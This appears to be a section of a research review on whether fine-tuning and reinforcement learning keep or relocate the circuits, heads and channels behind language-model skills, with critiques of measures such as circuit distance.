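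Gupta and colleagues' first controls for this experiment were unsatisfactory in Tülu 3, because some random sets of layers worked just as well. Those sets included the layer with the main head that turns the cue into an answer. When the team excluded that layer, the middle layers, and the layers with heads that attend to the suggested option, every random set moved the effect by less than 30 per cent. So the important heads stayed, and much of the change in behaviour came from the layers that supply them with information. The weight-copying test covered only some of each head's weights, so it does not rule out other changes inside the heads.

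Comparing the most important heads before and after training also suggests that a capability stays in place. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained one version of Qwen2.5 1.5B in nine ways and tested whether it would follow a statement in the prompt that contradicted what it had memorised. In six of the trained models, they ablated each of the 336 heads and ranked them by importance. Seven or eight of the starting model's top eight heads remained in the top eight each time. Two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average, and the top eight for a control task that required recalling facts shared none.

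DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 59 to 96 per cent on the kind of question used in training, so the heads persisted through a large change in behaviour. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The GRPO runs kept the same heads too, but they hardly changed whether the model followed the prompt, so this result is less informative. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment does not cover the step from base model to assistant.

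In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied smaller units called channels, each of which is one output of a weight matrix. They gave the same questions to two related models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, and ranked the channels by how much their outputs differed. They call the top 1 per cent, or 17,505 channels, specific to the ability the questions tested. When they repeated the comparison with a model fine-tuned for coding, they found many of the same channels and concluded that fine-tuning leaves them largely in place.

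This evidence is weaker because both comparisons include the same Instruct model, so a channel with unusual outputs in that model could rank highly both times. The channels also seem to depend more on language than on subject. Those for English mathematics overlapped by 68 per cent with those for English science, but by only 25 per cent with those for Arabic mathematics. Only 4 to 6 per cent of the selected channels were among the 1 per cent whose weights differed most between the two models, so a large change in weights was again a poor predictor of a large change in activity.

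### Circuits that change during supervised fine-tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025) objected that earlier studies had mostly used tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and two larger models on mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, and used EAP-IG to find circuits during fine-tuning. Relative to the size of the initial circuit, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes.

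Existing components may therefore have formed new connections, but part of the difference comes from how nodes and edges are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one edge. If four new edges replace four of a head's old ones, that counts as eight edge changes and possibly no node changes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue more forcefully that circuits move. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten epochs, usually while also training the model to keep its performance on a second task. Their components are single weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one head. They measured how much each connection mattered by patching it, and compared checkpoints $\theta$ and $\theta'$ with a measure they call circuit distance:

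$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_{i\to j}\big|I_{ij}^{\theta}-I_{ij}^{\theta'}\big|$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when they patch the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. They divide the sum by the largest range of effects to make tasks comparable.

Circuit stability, their second measure, uses only one checkpoint. They take two random samples of the task's examples, rank all the connections by importance on each sample, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A value near 1 means that the connections have nearly the same order of importance on both samples.

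These are some of their results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001. For the last three tasks, they used only questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

| Task | Initial accuracy | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | Under 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic | Under 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
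| Sentiment | 100% | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Resolving ambiguous references | 100% | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Gendered pronouns | 100% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits shift drastically while MLP circuits stay relatively stable, and that even fully mastered skills move within the network. The pronoun task is an exception to the first claim, because its MLP parts had a larger distance than its attention parts.

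### What circuit distance measures

A larger distance need not mean that anything moved. Suppose that three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 before fine-tuning:

| What happens | Effects afterwards | Circuit distance | Change in shares | Rank correlation with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit gets stronger | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Part of the circuit moves | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

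In the first case, every effect grows by half, so each connection's share of the total effect stays the same. In the second, a quarter of the total effect shifts to a connection that previously had none. The distance is 0.4 in both cases. Dividing by the range of effects does not solve this, because no divisor can turn the first distance into zero. A researcher could tell the cases apart by first converting each effect into a share of the total, or by correlating the rankings from the two checkpoints.

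Circuit stability doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It compares two samples at the same checkpoint, so it measures how repeatable the ranking is and can't show whether fine-tuning changed it. Attention had lower stability scores than MLPs on every task in the table, which is a reason to doubt the contrast between them. If attention estimates vary more between samples, their absolute differences will be larger even when the model has not changed. The same-checkpoint control described for pretraining would show how much of the reported distance is noise.

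The number of components could also inflate the figure for attention. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this division gives 4,096 attention matrices and 64 MLP matrices. If every connection changed by the same amount, a plain sum would be larger for attention. Chen and colleagues seem to have taken some kind of average, since their published values are very small, but their formula does not include one.

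They also write that many critical components for the pronoun task were replaced. They cite distances and stabilities as evidence, but these do not show how many components the old and new circuits shared.

### Training only the parts that carry a skill

An experiment on "locate-then-update" methods provides better evidence that circuits really move. These methods find the components responsible for a skill and fine-tune only those, freezing the rest of the model to protect its other abilities. But if the circuit moves during fine-tuning, they may freeze components that the skill will later depend on.

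Chen and colleagues compared training 800 components from the initial circuit with training 800 random ones. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the circuit components had no clear advantage over the random ones, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer parameters. They report that choosing components from the circuit did better than choosing at random with 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that is about 80 per cent of the model. Across all the sizes they tried, both approaches reached accuracies between 0.71 and 0.76.

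They then fine-tuned the model without restrictions, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and went back to the original model to train only the components in that later circuit. This worked considerably better, both on arithmetic and on the task the model was supposed to retain. Some of the change in the circuit was therefore probably a real move to different components. If fine-tuning had only strengthened every connection in proportion, the earlier and later circuits would have contained the same components, and training the later one would have brought no gain. But the model was bad at arithmetic at first, so this result doesn't show whether skills a model has already mastered move too.

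Chen and colleagues suggest that locate-then-update methods have a good reputation because people mostly use them to edit or remove factual knowledge, which depends more on the stable MLP blocks. Their comparison supports this only slightly. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, the forgetting score was 0.736 with selected components and 0.716 with random ones, compared with 0.955 and 0.952 for induction.

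An older result is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the MLP layers where a model stores a fact, then edited the fact at different layers. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit, even though facts in MLP blocks are the kind of capability that should stay in place. This can be explained without the fact having moved, because an edit has to make the model give the new answer, and changing a layer that had little to do with the old answer may do that.

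In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025), Guo and colleagues had more success using location to guide edits. They distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that merely have a large effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question came in a different format, and they made it harder to retrain the model to recover the old information. Location can therefore help with editing, but this depends on how the location is found and on whether an edit must pass such tests to count as successful.

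### Predicting the circuit after fine-tuning

Finding the later circuit normally requires fine-tuning the model first, which defeats the purpose of choosing what to fine-tune. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict it from a very short trial run on 1 per cent of the data, with 1 per cent of the usual learning rate. They treat the small parameter change from this run, $\Delta\theta$, as the direction of fine-tuning and extrapolate it by a factor $K$:

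$$E(\theta^I)\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac12\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E$ is the estimated effect of one component on the task, $\theta^I$ is the ideal parameters after fine-tuning, and $S$ is the gradient of $E$ with respect to the parameters. In a simple example, $E=\theta^2$, fine-tuning will move $\theta$ from 1 to 3, and the trial run moves it from 1 to 1.02. With $K=100$, the two gradients are 2 and 6, and the prediction is $1+\tfrac12(2+6)\times2=9$, which is correct. Using the trial model directly would give only 1.04.

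In practice, nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, and training may not continue in the same direction. They average the predictions over ten random values of $K$ from a range that depends on the task. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic when they used different ways of deciding where to concentrate the training:

| Basis for the choice | Whole matrices | Single weights |
|---|---|---|
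| No selection | 71.8% | 15.7% |
| Random | 76.4% | 43.8% |
| Importance in the initial model | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Importance after the trial run | 99.6% | 87.2% |
| Predicted importance after fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.8% |

For whole matrices, the trial run alone gives almost all of the benefit, but the extrapolation adds more for single weights and for harder sums. In this experiment, unlike the earlier arithmetic one, the initial model's circuit was better than a random choice, though the two barely differed on tests of logic and language.

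High accuracy alone does not prove that the prediction found the right place. As a more direct test, the three researchers also compared the predicted circuit with the one in a fully fine-tuned model, and found a closer match than with the circuit from either the initial model or the trial run. Most of their tasks have single-token answers. They regard extending the method to long answers, which most reinforcement learning involves, as an open problem.

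### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning heads

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, asked whether this training creates new attention heads for reasoning, meaning heads that are in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and, separately, with GRPO. Every 100 training steps, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for competition mathematics.

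Supervised fine-tuning added many heads to the circuit. About half of them appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added fewer heads, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. In another model, trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, about two thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit and all of its MLP blocks were still active.

The method probably exaggerates the number of new heads. For the base model, the clean text was an answer in that model's own style, such as "To determine the", and the corrupted text was the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, Park and colleagues swapped the two. The two searches therefore targeted circuits that handle different text, and they might have returned different heads even if the model had not changed. A fairer test would run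 both models on both kinds of text. Repeating the search at the same checkpoint would also show how much of the appearance and disappearance of heads under GRPO is noise.

Park and colleagues also removed groups of about five to ten heads from two reasoning models and measured accuracy on two mathematics competitions:

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
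| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| New "reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so removing the new heads led the smaller model to solve one fewer problem and the larger model to solve four more. On the AMC problems, removing the old heads lowered the smaller model's score more than removing the new ones did. These results do not establish that the new heads carry the ability to reason.

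Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly reuses what the base model already has. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, then compared features across the models. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes and largely preserved the base model's representations. They also found features that the reinforcement-learned model needed to do well outside its training domain. Amplifying these features in the base model improved its performance, which suggests that they were already present but underused.

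In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) followed small language models as they learned noughts and crosses with GRPO. When untrained models were forced to use the same answer format as the trained ones, they found the best move at most 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 76 per cent for the trained models. Yet Nagar and Tan found that training neither added nor removed information about any of the game concepts they tested, but changed which information was most prominent. In a middle layer of the best model, the activations at first mainly separated positions by whose turn it was, and later in training by how far the game had progressed.

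A model can therefore improve greatly without forming a new representation that these tests detect, although it may have learned something the tests didn't cover. The researchers measured prominence along one axis of a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional summary similar to UMAP, and that axis may not mean the same thing at different checkpoints. Their evidence about which information was present is more reliable.

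*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) uses edge attribution patching to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and reports that activity in their internal connections is stronger and more varied afterward. Stronger activity would fit the case where a circuit stays in place and all its effects grow.

The evidence suggests that models reuse existing heads rather than create dedicated reasoning heads. It is incomplete, because none of these studies both tracked the same heads on identical reasoning text through reinforcement learning and measured how much results vary between repeated searches.

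### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Prakash and colleagues' results can support either conclusion. The original 72 heads still gave 88 or 89 per cent of the arithmetic-tuned models' accuracy, so the circuit seems to have stayed in place. But the circuit also grew to 175 heads, so the Jaccard overlap between the old and new circuits is only about 0.41, which on its own looks like a large change.

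The unit being compared matters for a similar reason. Gupta and Gupta compared only the eight most important heads, whereas Chen and colleagues' circuit distance adds up changes across every connection. Both results would be right if the main heads all stayed in place while thousands of weak connections changed.

The tasks differ too. Llama-7B could already answer two thirds of the questions about boxes, and the models fine-tuned from it were trained on arithmetic or conversation, not on boxes. Chen and colleagues trained their models on the task itself. For Mistral-7B, they found attention distances of 0.80 to 1.12 on tasks that the model had mastered and 1.35 to 1.89 on those it had not. This fits the idea that learning new skills causes more reorganisation. The distances could also be larger because effects grow as the model gets better at a task, which circuit distance also counts.

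The amount of training made little difference in two studies. Prakash and colleagues obtained nearly the same result with LoRA as with updates to all the weights. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 500 to 100,000, the attention distance only fell from 1.57 to 1.50. It changed more when they raised the number of other tasks the model had to retain from none to ten, rising from 1.43 to 1.85 for induction. An extremely small update may still leave a behaviour unchanged. The final reinforcement-learning stage of Tülu 3 70B changed the weights 45 times less than the same stage did in the 8B model, and Gupta and colleagues found no change in how strongly cues affected the 70B model.

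Training can also disrupt a capability so much that it no longer makes sense to ask whether it stayed in place. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on induction alone, accuracy fell from 45 per cent to zero by the second epoch, began to recover only in the fifth, and ended at 88 per cent. Most of the circuit distance had accumulated by the end of the first epoch. The model seems to have lost the skill and learned it again, rather than kept it while its location changed.

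Training can also be designed to move a capability. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the least important connections from a circuit and trained a small adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. Each cut had to preserve accuracy on the task and general language performance. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than the ones EAP-IG found in the unmodified models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so the reduction came mainly from changing the weights. Training can therefore concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections while preserving it, but the objective in ordinary fine-tuning has no term that rewards this.
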